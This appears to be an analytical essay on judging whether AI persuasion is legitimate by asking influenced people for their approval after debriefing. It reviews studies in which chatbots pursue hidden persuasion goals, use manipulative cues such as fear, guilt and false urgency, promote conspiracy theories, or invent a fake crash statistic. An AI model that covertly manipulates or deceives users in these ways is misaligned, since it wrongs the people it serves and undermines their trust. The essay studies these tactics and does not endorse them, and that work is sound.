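# Post-hoc reflective endorsement as a test of legitimate AI influence

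## Why researchers would ask influenced people for a verdict

Post-hoc reflective endorsement is a proposed test of whether an AI system influenced someone legitimately. After being influenced, the person hears how the influence worked and says whether they approve of it. Influence here means any change an AI system causes in a person's beliefs, preferences or choices, whether or not the change was acceptable. The test responds to a measurement problem, which an invented case illustrates.

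Ana believes that her town should keep its small hospital instead of merging it with a larger one forty kilometres away. She asks a chatbot on the regional health authority's website about the plan. The chatbot gives her accurate figures on surgical deaths in small hospitals. It also tells her, at some length, the true story of a local man who died because no specialist was on duty. By the end of the conversation, Ana favours the merger. A week later she reads in the newspaper that the authority had instructed the chatbot to talk residents out of opposing it.

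Ana could reasonably feel used, since she thought the chatbot was an adviser. She could also not mind, because the figures were real, she would have wanted to know them, and health authorities have always had opinions about hospitals. A researcher could measure how much her opinion shifted or label the tactics in the transcript, but neither would do much to settle from outside whether the chatbot treated her acceptably.

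### What belief shift measures

Belief shift is the difference between a person's rating of a claim before and after an interaction. If Ana rates her agreement with "the town should keep its hospital" at 80 out of 100 before and 35 after, her belief shift is −45. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tests a chat interface that exposes manipulative tactics during a conversation. It calculates belief shift this way, with the scale arranged so that a positive number means movement toward the chatbot's hidden objective. The measure is easy to collect and to compare across groups. It shows how much an AI system changed someone's belief, but not how the system did so or whether the belief moved toward the truth.

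Two conversations with very different merits can change people's beliefs by about the same amount. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked participants to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had them discuss it with a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against it. In the second of their four experiments, with 814 participants and the ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. Arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9 points, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. But an automated fact-check rated 22.8% of the checkable claims false when the chatbot was promoting a theory, compared with 4.5% when it was debunking one.

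The distribution of the results doesn't help either. In the first experiment, which used a version of the model without its safeguards, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the promoting group. A test that flagged large shifts would therefore have flagged corrections more often.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a person's starting state is a poor baseline for harm, because people change without being manipulated and many changes do them good. A news recommender that keeps its readers informed, for example, constantly changes their beliefs. They discuss a better baseline, an estimate of how the person would have changed without the system. For Ana, that would be an estimate of what she would have come to think by reading the newspaper. It would show more accurately how much the chatbot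 changed her opinion, but not whether it should have.

### A word that already contains a judgment

The natural next question is whether the chatbot manipulated her. But manipulation, as people ordinarily use the word, is a moralized concept, which means nobody can apply it without making a moral judgment. In his survey of definitions for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle says the simplest moralized definition is "wrongful influence", perhaps with coercion excluded. On that definition, a researcher who reports that the chatbot manipulated Ana has reported that it wronged her, and no experiment could find acceptable manipulation.

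Few philosophers like defining manipulation as wrong. Allen Wood, whom Noggle quotes, argues that moral argument should begin from facts about a situation that give reasons to condemn or approve it, and that words such as "manipulation" are more useful when they refer to those facts. He compares such a definition to defining murder as wrongful homicide, under which anyone who calls a killing murder has already decided that it was wrong.

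Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum try to define manipulation without a verdict. They define it as hidden influence, which people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. A researcher can investigate what Ana knew and what she could have found out. But people also call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulation, though these are easy to notice as they happen. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would include too much, such as dressing up for a job interview.

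Some writers use "manipulation" in its widest sense. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss uses it more or less as a synonym for "influence", and the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who treats much ordinary social smoothing-over as manipulation, argues that it is "not even typically bad". A researcher could count instances of manipulation in that sense without making moral judgments. But Ana could not learn from the count whether she had anything to complain about, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, we would still have to ask which manipulation is wrong, and why.

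The same difficulty arises with particular tactics as with the general word. One of Noggle's examples is making a woman feel guilty about what she plans to do, but he adds that this is perhaps not manipulative if her plan is seriously immoral. So anyone who codes a guilt appeal as manipulative also judges the plan, at least tacitly. Appeals to fear raise the same problem. Graphic warnings about smoking are not obviously manipulative even when they contain no new information, presumably because smoking is about as dangerous as the pictures suggest. In Ana's case, the coder would have to decide whether the story of the man who died frightened her more than the facts warrant. That depends on how one weighs a rare death against a forty-kilometre drive, which is what the town was arguing about.

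### Google DeepMind's two measures

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured tactics and effects side by side. They recruited 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India and tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in public policy, finance and health. Participants first rated their position from 0 to 100, such as their support for a policy or their preference between two supplements. Most then talked with the model for at least five turns, while a control group turned over one-sided information cards. All participants then rated their position again.

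The model had a covert goal in every conversation, such as getting the participant to oppose the policy. Under what the researchers call explicit steering, they also told it to use specific manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it the goal without those cues and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or depreciates a person's capacity to reason. They consider the process itself always harmful, even when nothing bad comes of it, and use the frequency of eight manipulative cues as a proxy for that harm. The cues are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning, doubt about one's environment, doubt about one's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. The researchers used a second language model as a judge to find these cues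 in the replies, and they report the share of replies with at least one. They did this only for public policy, the domain in which they had validated the judge. Its accuracy was .948 on clear examples and .573 on a harder set in which the team had deliberately included many borderline replies.

The moral words in the study's definitions start to matter with borderline replies. The study defines an appeal to fear as stimulating "excessive" negative emotions, and scapegoating as laying blame "unfairly". To apply these definitions, a judge has to decide how much fear the facts deserve and who is really at fault. For example, one of the policies in the study was police use of live facial recognition. A reply that dwells on innocent people in jail after a false match could be an appeal to fear or a fair warning, depending on how serious the judge thinks the danger is. The definition of a guilt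 appeal, by contrast, covers making people feel that they have acted wrongly or harmed others whether or not they did, so it also includes deserved reproaches.

The researchers' second measure, which they call persuasive efficacy, covers effects on belief and behaviour. They recorded whether participants strengthened their initial view or switched to the opposing one, and whether they made a commitment in principle or a commitment of money. In the policy domain, these commitments were signing a petition and donating part of a bonus to charity. The charities were fictitious, but participants did not know that yet. The researchers explain in a footnote that the measure includes changes that may have come from ordinary persuasion as well as from manipulative cues.

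The two measures did not agree. The table gives the policy results. An odds ratio above 1 means the outcome was more likely after talking with the model than after reading the cards. The last column reports a test of the difference between the two kinds of steering.

| Public policy | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
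| Strengthened belief (odds ratio) | 1.46 | 1.39 | .793 |
| Flipped belief (odds ratio) | 2.10 | 1.83 | .400 |
| Signed petition (odds ratio) | 1.34 | 1.25 | .553 |
| Donated money (odds ratio) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.0 |

More than three times as many replies contained a cue under explicit steering, but no outcome differed significantly. Among individual cues, appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less movement toward the model's position, while othering and maligning, and doubt about one's environment, were correlated with more belief change. The team did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons.

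The null result does not hold everywhere outside public policy. Explicit steering strengthened more people's existing preferences than non-explicit steering in both finance and health, and it flipped more preferences in health. The team counted no cues in those conversations, so the relation between cues and outcomes there is unknown. The comparison is also limited because participants under both kinds of steering were talking to a model with a hidden goal. If the hidden goal is what wrongs people, the model wronged both groups in the same way, and a count of cues would miss it.

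### How far labellers agree

Counting tactics also depends on competent people labeling the same reply the same way. Smith and colleagues tested this because their interface needed labels to display. Two of them independently annotated 100 replies, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was between .352 and .486. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. A language-model classifier's agreement with the two annotators was .010 to .106, close to chance.

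Smith and colleagues gave up on the classifier and had their chatbot commit to a tactic, or to none, before it wrote each reply. That worked in an experiment where they controlled the chatbot, but an outsider examining a commercial system has only the text.

The pilot was small, and two raters are too few to show whether the categories were flawed or the replies were hard to code. But the raters were collaborators on a project that had already adopted a list of 17 tactics. Strangers with different politics, coding conversations about hospital closures, would probably not agree more than they did.

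### Letting the influenced person judge

In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses, Robert Goodin proposed a test of manipulation that comes close to asking influenced people for a verdict. His test is whether an influence is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the putative will of the people subject to it. Researchers applying it have to guess what those people would want, but they can ask them when they are available.

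Ana would learn what the authority had instructed the chatbot to do and how the chatbot did it, and would then say whether she approves. This approach is appealing partly because she judges the influence by her own values. She may care a great deal about surgical safety and like people to press the facts on her, including the upsetting story. A neighbour who finds any undisclosed agenda insulting could reject an identical conversation, and neither of them need be mistaken. The approach also makes appeals to guilt easier to assess. If a chatbot shames two people into repaying old debts, one may be grateful and the other may find the shame out of all proportion. Each would be relying on their own view of the debt, whereas an outside coder would have had to supply one for them.

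The other attraction is that researchers don't have to agree on a list of bad tactics first. They still have to describe accurately what the chatbot did, which is hard, but they don't have to call it "manipulative".

Researchers have to describe an influence before asking people to judge it, because people who don't know about it are in a poor position to do so. Participants in the DeepMind study rated the model before their debriefing, the disclosure at the end of a study. The model had been instructed to win them over, yet after the policy conversations they leaned toward agreeing that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves (an average of 3.64 out of 5 under non-explicit steering and 3.50 under explicit steering). Costello and colleagues also collected ratings before disclosing the deception. Their participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy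 theories higher than the debunking one for new information and argument quality, and thought the two about equally unbiased. Reflective endorsement asks for approval only after accurate disclosure and time to think, much as a deliberative poll asks citizens for their opinion after they have heard the arguments.

A researcher who uses the test still takes a moral position, which is that Ana has some authority over how others may change her mind. Anyone who thinks the hidden instruction wronged her, whatever she says later, will not accept the result. But the researcher can state that position once, before collecting data. A coder using a list of tactics has to make a new judgment about fear, guilt or blame in every transcript, usually without writing it down.

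## What reflective endorsement means

Under this test, an influence on a person is legitimate only if the person approves of the way it influenced them, after an accurate account of how it worked and adequate time to think. Replacing "only if" with "if" or "to the degree that" changes how much authority Ana gets. The account has to be accurate because someone who approves of a false account has not approved of the influence. The time matters because Ana may be furious on the day she reads the newspaper and calmer by the weekend. She also has to approve of how the chatbot changed her mind, which is different from being content with the opinion she ended up with.

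### Necessary, sufficient or evidence

"Only if" makes endorsement a necessary condition. If Ana hears the whole story and disapproves, the influence was illegitimate, however good the figures were. This gives every influenced person a veto, even people with poor reasons, such as a man who resents his doctor's blunt and correct warning because it spoiled his holiday. Someone who holds this view can still add further conditions, such as that the chatbot told the truth, so approval need not be enough. Hardly anyone gets a debriefing after an ordinary conversation, so if the condition required actual approval, nearly all influence would be illegitimate. The condition has to be that the person would approve if someone told them the whole story and asked.

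"If" makes endorsement a sufficient condition. Once Ana approves, nothing else about the conversation can show that the chatbot treated her illegitimately. Suppose the authority broke a law by steering the chatbot, or the merger closes a ward her neighbour depends on. Someone with this view can still say that the authority wronged the public or the neighbour, but not that it wronged Ana. They must also accept her approval when the influence itself produced it, unless they add a condition that excludes such cases. If she disapproves, the influence may or may not have been legitimate.

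On the "to the degree that" reading, Ana's informed endorsement is evidence of whatever makes the influence legitimate, perhaps that it respected her ability to reason. A researcher who takes this view has to say what makes an influence legitimate, which reopens part of the argument about manipulation that the test was meant to avoid. They also need a reason to think people's answers reliably indicate it.

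Suppose, for illustration, that people endorse 80% of legitimate influences and 60% of illegitimate ones. If an influence initially had a 50% chance of being legitimate, an endorsement raises that probability to 57%, and a refusal to endorse lowers it to 33%. The refusal is therefore stronger evidence than the endorsement. If people endorsed both kinds of influence 80% of the time, neither answer would change the probability.

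### Approving one's own desires

The philosophical background to the test is a debate about when a person's motives are really their own. Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

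Frankfurt's best-known examples are drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants to act on the second desire. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same conflict but no preference about which desire he acts on. Frankfurt thinks a person exercises free will by bringing their will into line with their second-order volitions. An accidental match isn't enough. In a passage quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College, he says a person can feel unfree on realizing that the match is "only a happy chance". According to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, it follows that an addict who is glad to be one takes the drug freely and is responsible for taking it, but lacks free will, because it is a coincidence that he wants to act on the desire that moves him.

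So Ana's approval of her new wish for a merger would not show that she had any control over acquiring it. Frankfurt's account also concerns how a person's desires fit together now, wherever they came from. He was writing about free will, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy, or self-government.

Gerald Dworkin brought the idea closer to a test of influence. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he argued that a person is autonomous only when he identifies with the influences that motivate him and makes them his own. Dworkin's procedural constraints require that nothing influence this identification in ways that make it "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice, *Personal Autonomy*, 1999).

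In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), partly in response to objections, Dworkin dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires. He instead required, among other things, that they be able to ask whether they do. On his earlier view, Ana's answer in the debriefing would help decide whether her new preference is autonomous. On his later view, she could be autonomous whichever way she answered, and the debriefing would help her mainly by revealing the influence, which she can't question if she doesn't know about it.

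In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, John Christman denies that the capacity to examine oneself is enough for autonomy. A person might have that capacity, never use it, and keep acting from traits she would find unacceptable if she did. Christman does not consider her autonomous. He thinks her autonomy depends on what she would find if she examined herself, including how she came to have those traits.

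### Approving how a desire arose

Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, set out three conditions for being autonomous with respect to a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes them in full, and in paraphrase they are:

1. The person paid attention to how the desire was developing and did not resist, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention.
2. The lack of resistance did not, or would not, come about under the influence of anything that inhibits self-reflection.
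3. The self-reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The first condition concerns the time when the desire was forming. Ana fails it if she would have closed the window had someone shown her the authority's instruction halfway through her conversation, even if she shrugs when she reads the newspaper a week later. The second deals with people who don't resist because they can't reflect properly, for example under hypnosis. For the third, Christman requires only beliefs without manifest contradictions and preferences that aren't circular. He doesn't require objectively good reasons, because autonomy would then have little to do with the judgments real people make. Mele reports that Christman later wanted to require minimal rationality in the present as well as in reflection on how the desire developed.

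Christman says that for any process a critic names, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. He therefore does not list forbidden processes.

By 2009, in *The Politics of Persons*, Christman had replaced resistance with alienation. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) quotes the new account, which has five conditions. Two concern competence and require that the person can form effective intentions on the basis of a characteristic and has the general capacity to reflect critically on it. The other three describe an imagined reflection. The person thinks about the characteristic at length, in varied conditions and in light of an adequate description of how it arose. She does not end up alienated from it, and no distorting factor constrains her thinking. Being alienated means feeling and judging that the characteristic can have no place in an acceptable story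 of her life. Christman's examples of distorting factors, given in the earlier chapter, include drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation, and an education that leaves little room for questions.

The same chapter has an example of a trait that fails. A woman discovers that she is devoted to revolutionary politics only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow the devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in doubt. But for Christman she has to reject the devotion itself, and disapproving of how she acquired it is not enough. Someone can think her parents raised her too restrictively and still accept the character she developed, and she is autonomous with respect to that character.

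Christman's account and the test give different results in this case. If a researcher asked this woman whether she approves of how her parents influenced her, she would say no, so their influence was illegitimate on the reading that makes approval necessary for legitimacy. For Christman, it would be enough that she can live with the result while knowing the process. His 2009 account also covers only "basic organizing values and commitments", and an opinion about a hospital merger is rarely one of those. The account supports asking people to reflect on the history of an attitude, but not the conclusion that their approval makes the history acceptable.

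Christman chose non-alienation because wholehearted endorsement seemed to ask too much of people, who mostly have mixed feelings about themselves. Quante objects that Christman moves between alienation and deep alienation. If only deep alienation rules out autonomy, people can be badly at odds with themselves and still qualify as autonomous, but if milder kinds also rule it out, the account is about as demanding as the one it replaced. A researcher also has to choose a threshold for "approves". Ana might say, "I wouldn't have chosen it, but it doesn't bother me much." She isn't alienated from her new opinion, but she hasn't endorsed the influence either, so a study that counted her answer as approval would be using a weaker test.

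### Beliefs that people would give up

Christman wrote mostly about desires and, in 1991, left open whether his model applies to beliefs. Raymond Geuss's *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981) deals with beliefs directly. It is about Jürgen Habermas and the Frankfurt School, a group of social theorists who wanted to explain why people accept arrangements that harm them. A critic can object to the beliefs behind this acceptance because they are untrue, because they help keep an unjust power in place, or because of how people came to hold them.

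The objection to origins is the one that matters for the test. Geuss, quoted in a reader's review on LibraryThing, explains that for Habermas the falsity of ideology is "reflective unacceptability", meaning that people could only have acquired the belief under coercion. They would give it up if they understood how they came to hold it, so critical theorists want to tell them. *Critical theory in Frankfurt School* (2013), a blog post on the book, quotes Geuss on the aim of "making agents aware of hidden coercion, thereby freeing them from that coercion".

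A researcher could try something similar with Ana by asking her to rate the merger a third time, after the debriefing. If she returned to her old view, that would suggest her new one had depended on not knowing where it came from. But the researcher would still have to ask whether she approves of the influence, because people can keep a belief and reject its origin. Ana might look up the surgical deaths herself, still favour the merger because of what she finds, and think the authority had no right to steer her. She might also decide that the chatbot was fair but return to her old view because of ambulance times.

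### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024) applies the standard of informed endorsement to AI systems. Tarsney wants definitions of deception and manipulation that cover true but misleading statements and don't depend on whether a language model has intentions. He also wants to avoid paternalism. A standard that only required people to end up with justified beliefs would allow a chatbot to hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects to convince them, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. Tarsney prefers to compare a statement's effect with what the person herself would think in favourable circumstances.

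Tarsney calls those circumstances semi-ideal conditions. A person is in semi-ideal conditions with respect to a question or choice if she has been given all the available relevant information and enough time to deliberate, given the difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet. Tarsney does not assume that she deliberates well or draws the right conclusions. He argues that if the conditions were more ideal, nobody could know what she would think in them, and anyone guessing could substitute their own opinions.

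He defines a statement as deceptive if it tends to move a person's beliefs about a question further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, and as manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour in a choice further from what she would endorse under those conditions. She would endorse a belief or choice if, from that better-informed position, she would consider it appropriate for herself as she actually is. He words it this way because a fully informed person would see no point in gathering more information, though her actual self may badly need to.

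For a yes-or-no question, one can measure the distance in probabilities. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that the merger would reduce deaths, but would say 50% after reading everything public on the subject. A chatbot that tends to raise her estimate to 65% is not deceptive, because it leaves her 15 points from 50% instead of 30. A chatbot that tends to raise it to 85% or lower it to 10% is deceptive, because she ends up 35 or 40 points away. For choices, Tarsney suggests a simpler comparison, under which a statement is manipulative if it tends to make her pick an option that she would, from the better-informed position, consider worse than the one she would have picked without the statement.

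Tarsney says he is concerned with outcomes rather than process. His example is an AI system so trustworthy that people believe it without deliberating. It arguably bypasses their reasoning, but he doesn't object if it leads them to beliefs they would endorse. He also thinks manipulation can happen in the open, as it does in advertising. So the health authority's chatbot could pass his test if a well-informed Ana would favour the merger, even if Ana rejects how it persuaded her. An honest adviser with outdated figures could fail the test even if Ana has no complaint about how the adviser behaved.

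The imagined Ana and the real Ana also have different information. Tarsney's imagined Ana has the public evidence about hospitals, while a debriefing gives the real Ana an account of the chatbot. That account was not available, in Tarsney's sense, until the newspaper published the authority's instruction. He proposes a legal requirement that would help with this, under which AI-generated content would have to carry a record of the prompt that produced it.

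### What people would say and what they do say

Tarsney and Christman both use hypothetical tests, which depend on what a person would think after reflection, whether or not she ever reflects. A post-hoc test relies on the answer a person actually gives.

A hypothetical test can cover everyone, including people who never learn of an influence, and a developer can apply it before releasing a system. But somebody has to work out what the person would say. Quante notes that, in Christman's account, an onlooker can reflect on the person's behalf. An onlooker who works for the health authority may find it easy to imagine Ana approving. A researcher can avoid this guesswork by asking Ana, but she may have skimmed the explanation, had ten minutes to consider it instead of a week, or not want to look gullible.

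Asking about an attitude can also change it. Christman describes a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake the relationship. A debriefing could similarly leave Ana warier of health authorities than if she had thought the matter over on her own.

Tarsney tries to keep the two kinds of test close together by choosing conditions in which researchers could place people, or nearly so. They could compare people's beliefs before a conversation, their beliefs after it, and the beliefs they endorse in the closest researchers can get to semi-ideal conditions. He doesn't think this is practical on a large scale, since evaluating a single model would take thousands of hours of human work, so he would give most of the checking to other AI systems trained for the purpose.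 That would bring the guesswork back, though developers could train those systems on what people concluded after careful inquiry.

### Consent, satisfaction and silence

Several other attitudes are easy to confuse with endorsement. Consent comes before the influence and permits it. If the website had displayed a notice that the chatbot presents the authority's position, and Ana had clicked "accept", she would have consented to something, but she could still disapprove once she saw how hard the chatbot had pressed her. In the original story, she could approve even though she never consented. Whether later approval can make up for missing consent is a separate dispute.

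A person can be satisfied without knowing about the influence. Ana could have given the chatbot five stars on the evening of her conversation, a week before she learned about the authority's instruction.

Forgiveness requires knowledge, but it is nearly the opposite of endorsement, because Ana can only forgive the authority if she thinks it wronged her. People who endorse the influence and people who have forgiven it may both agree with a survey item such as "I am fine with what happened", and the researcher cannot tell them apart. Counting complaints is even worse, because people who were never told about the influence have nothing to complain about, and many who were told will not think an opinion about a hospital is worth writing a letter about.

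One can also ask whether the influence would have worked if the chatbot had announced it. This question is about cause and effect, and a person could answer yes to it and no to whether they approve of the influence, or the reverse. Nagging works in full view, and its targets often resent it. Ana might have changed her mind even with the authority's instruction at the top of the screen, because the figures impressed her, and still object that nobody showed her the instruction. A surprise birthday party is an example of the reverse, since it depends on secrecy and people often approve of it afterwards.

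### A frank friend and a surprise party

Suppose Ana's friend Luis tells her that he thinks she is wrong about the hospital and that he intends to change her mind. He gives his reasons, she argues back, and he persuades her. A debriefing would tell her nothing new, since she already knows what he did and why. She will probably approve, and on all three readings her approval counts in his favour.

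But Ana might not approve. Perhaps she dislikes it when friends lobby her, or is still sore about losing the argument. If her endorsement is necessary for legitimacy, then Luis influenced her illegitimately, though he was open and honest and she was free to change the subject. Someone could accept this conclusion if Ana had once asked him to leave politics out of their friendship. Without such a request, the requirement seems to give her too much power over what counts as fair treatment. If her endorsement is instead evidence of legitimacy, her refusal is a reason to look at the conversation again, and a second look turns up nothing wrong.

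A surprise party is a harder case for the test. Ana's brother tells her that they are having a quiet dinner with his colleagues. She goes along and finds forty people waiting to celebrate her fiftieth birthday. She had not consented, and the plan would have failed if he had told her about it. If an AI assistant had told her the same story, and the plan counted as available information, the story would be deceptive under Tarsney's definitions because it moved her further from the truth about the evening. It would not be manipulative if a fully informed Ana would still choose to go.

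A woman is delighted when her brother gets her to a party by inventing a dinner. Her delight doesn't settle whether his influence was legitimate, because she may be delighted with the party and not with the lie. If he had told her that their mother was in hospital, she could have enjoyed the party and still never forgiven him for the lie. So someone has to ask her about the lie. If she thinks about it and says that a made-up dinner is a perfectly good way to get her to a party, the influence was legitimate on the reading that treats reflective endorsement as sufficient, even though it worked by deceiving her.

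Suppose a man lies to his sister as they drive to a restaurant. He can't yet know whether she will endorse the lie. If its legitimacy depends on the verdict she actually gives, it is undecided during the drive, and a headache that evening could change the outcome. If it depends on what she would say after accurate disclosure and enough time, there may already be an answer, and he is relying on knowing his sister well enough to guess it. A health authority that talks to thousands of strangers through a chatbot has much less knowledge on which to base such a guess.

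## What a debriefing tells people and what it asks them

Psychologists already debrief participants they have deceived in an experiment. They developed debriefing to undo the effects of deception, so a researcher who wants participants to judge the influence has to add a question asking them to, and take more care over what they hear before they answer.

### The rules on deception

Athabasca University's *Principle H* reproduces a debriefing principle that the American Psychological Association (APA) had in place by 1982. It required investigators to explain the nature of the study to participants after collecting the data, and to try to remove any misconceptions. Investigators could delay or withhold the explanation for scientific or humane reasons, but then had to make sure that participants came to no harm.

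Under the current APA ethics code, psychologists may deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no workable alternative exists. They may not deceive people about research reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data. They must also take reasonable steps to correct misconceptions they know about. The APA is revising the code, and its December 2024 draft keeps both the explanation and the option to withdraw data. *Ethics Committee Presents*, a programme for the APA's August 2026 convention, lists a session on the "current draft".

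The US federal rules for human-subjects research that federal departments conduct or support (eCFR) require less. A review board, which approves such research, can let researchers leave information out of the consent process if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and participants' rights and welfare don't suffer. Researchers must then give participants "additional pertinent information after participation", but only "whenever appropriate". A separate provision exempts brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults from most of the rules. Experiments involving deception qualify only if participants agreed in advance to be unaware of, or misled about, the study's nature or purposes. Neither provision mentions withdrawing data. A federal advisory committee's recommendations, published by the US health department, HHS (2017), add that researchers running these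 exempt experiments "should consider debriefing".

Universities have their own requirements. At Northern Illinois University, a debriefing after deception must explain at least what the study was really about, why the investigator thought deception was necessary, and how participants' beliefs differed from reality. It must also offer participants the chance to withdraw their data. The University of North Carolina's guidance page, *Research Involving Deception or Withholding of Information*, leaves that decision to the review board, which "may require" the offer.

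These rules correct false beliefs and protect participants, but none requires researchers to ask people what they think of how the study influenced them. The offer to withdraw data comes closest, since Northern Illinois University describes it as compensation for the missing consent. Under the APA code, psychologists whose study involves deception may also record participants and wait until the debriefing to ask for consent to use the recording. In both cases participants decide what happens to their data, and that decision may not reflect what they think of the deception. Someone who resents the deception may leave her data in because she wants the results published. Another participant may withdraw hers because she said something embarrassing about her sister, even though she didn't mind being deceived.

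Withdrawals can also distort an endorsement study. Suppose 120 of 200 participants approve of an influence and 80 disapprove, so the endorsement rate is 60%. If 20 of those who disapprove are annoyed enough to withdraw their data, the rate among the remaining 180 rises to 67%. The researcher should report how many people withdrew, so that readers can calculate that the true rate lies between 60% and 70%.

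Some research ethicists think a debriefing should include an apology. In an endorsement study, the researcher may well owe one, but should give it only after participants have judged whether they were wronged, because an apology implies that they were.

### What to disclose

Ben, an invented participant, thinks seat belts make little difference in the back of a car because the front seats would stop him. He joins a study of what he believes is a travel assistant. The assistant tells him that a national crash review found unbelted back-seat passengers were eleven times as likely to die as belted ones. His agreement with the statement "wearing a seat belt in the back substantially reduces the risk of death" rises from 40 to 80 out of 100. The statement is true, but the review that convinced him never took place.

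His debriefing might read:

> The travel assistant you talked to was an AI system. Without telling you, we instructed it to persuade you that people should wear seat belts in the back seat. It asked about your children and then mentioned them when it described crashes. It also told you about a national crash review in which unbelted passengers were eleven times as likely to die. The assistant made up the review and the number. On average, people who talked to the assistant moved 22 points towards its view on a 100-point scale. People who read a neutral page about car travel moved 3 points.

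The text first states that the assistant was an AI system, because some people object to a machine persuading them even when they would accept the same argument from a person. It then gives the goal and who set it. Ana might object mainly to the health authority's instruction, which a debriefing that listed only the chatbot's arguments would have left out.

Describing the tactics is harder, because the wording can imply a judgement. If the researcher writes that the assistant "exploited your love for your children", Ben can hardly approve, but if the wording is "personalised its examples", he may not realize there is anything to judge. A reasonable standard is that someone who approves of the tactic and someone who objects to it should both accept the description as fair. "It asked about your children and then mentioned them when it described crashes" probably meets that standard.

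The debriefing also has to identify every false claim, which is laborious when a language model writes a different conversation for each participant. The researcher must either have every transcript checked or restrict the model to a few prepared falsehoods. Akbulut and colleagues could more easily identify the fictions built into their experiment because they had invented them. In their finance study, for example, participants could invest part of a bonus in a simulated market, and they learned in the debriefing that no investment had taken place.

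The last item is how far people in general moved. Ben moved 40 points, but nobody can say how many of those the assistant caused, because he might have moved a little just from thinking about car crashes for ten minutes. Researchers can use the comparison group to estimate the assistant's average effect, here 19 points, but the debriefing should not present that average as the effect on Ben. He may also be a poor judge of what moved him, so telling him only "you may have been influenced" would leave him to guess.

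The average may also spare participants some embarrassment by showing them that other people were fooled too. One example in the HHS recommendations is a simulated dating app on which a member of the research team, posing as a prospective date, rejects every student. The advisory committee expected many students to feel ashamed and humiliated by both the rejection and the debriefing. Learning that a made-up number changed one's mind is less painful, but people who feel foolish may answer the next question defensively.

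### Checking that people understood

People who skim the disclosure aren't judging the influence it describes. Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a video and a text, followed by a mandatory comprehension quiz. An endorsement study needs a similar quiz before the endorsement question, with items such as "Where did the figure of eleven times come from?" and "What had the researchers instructed the assistant to do?" Someone who guesses has a 25% chance of answering one four-option question correctly, but only about a 1.6% chance of answering all three correctly if there are three.

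The quiz questions should be about what happened. Someone who understood the disclosure and didn't mind what the assistant did would get an item such as "True or false: the assistant treated you unfairly" wrong. Participants who fail can reread the disclosure and retake the quiz. If the researcher removes them from the study instead, the endorsement rate describes only careful readers, who may be less forgiving about invented statistics than other people.

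Ben may also understand the debriefing but not believe it. He has just learned that the researchers misled him, and he may suspect that the debriefing is another part of the experiment. The researchers can ask how confident he is that the debriefing is accurate and report the results separately for people who doubted it. Showing him his own transcript with the false claim marked would also help.

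### Approving the belief or the method

Outcome endorsement is approval of the belief or choice a person ended up with, and means endorsement is approval of how they were brought to it. Ben could endorse both, only the outcome, only the means, or neither.

| Approves of his new belief | Approves of the method | What Ben might say |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "I'm glad I wear a belt now, and a boring real number wouldn't have got through to me." |
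| Yes | No | "I'm glad I wear a belt now, but you should have used the real figures." |
| No | Yes | "I wish I didn't think about this in every taxi, but making up a number is fair in a safety campaign." |
| No | No | "You lied to me, and now I don't know what to think about seat belts." |

The test of legitimacy depends on whether Ben endorses the means, so the influence passes in the first and third rows. The third row will probably be rare, but it shows that people can approve of the method without being pleased with its result. The second row matters most for the design of the question, because people in it like the result but object to the method, and could answer a vague question either way.

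Suppose that of 100 participants, 40 approve of both the belief and the method, 35 approve only of the belief, 5 approve only of the method, and 20 approve of neither. A researcher who asks about the belief will report 75% endorsement, and one who asks about the method will report 45%. A researcher who asks "Are you happy with how this turned out?" could get almost any number between those two, depending on how people read the question.

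Small changes in wording can therefore change what the study measures:

| Question | What a "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Are you glad that you now hold this view? | Ben approves of the outcome. |
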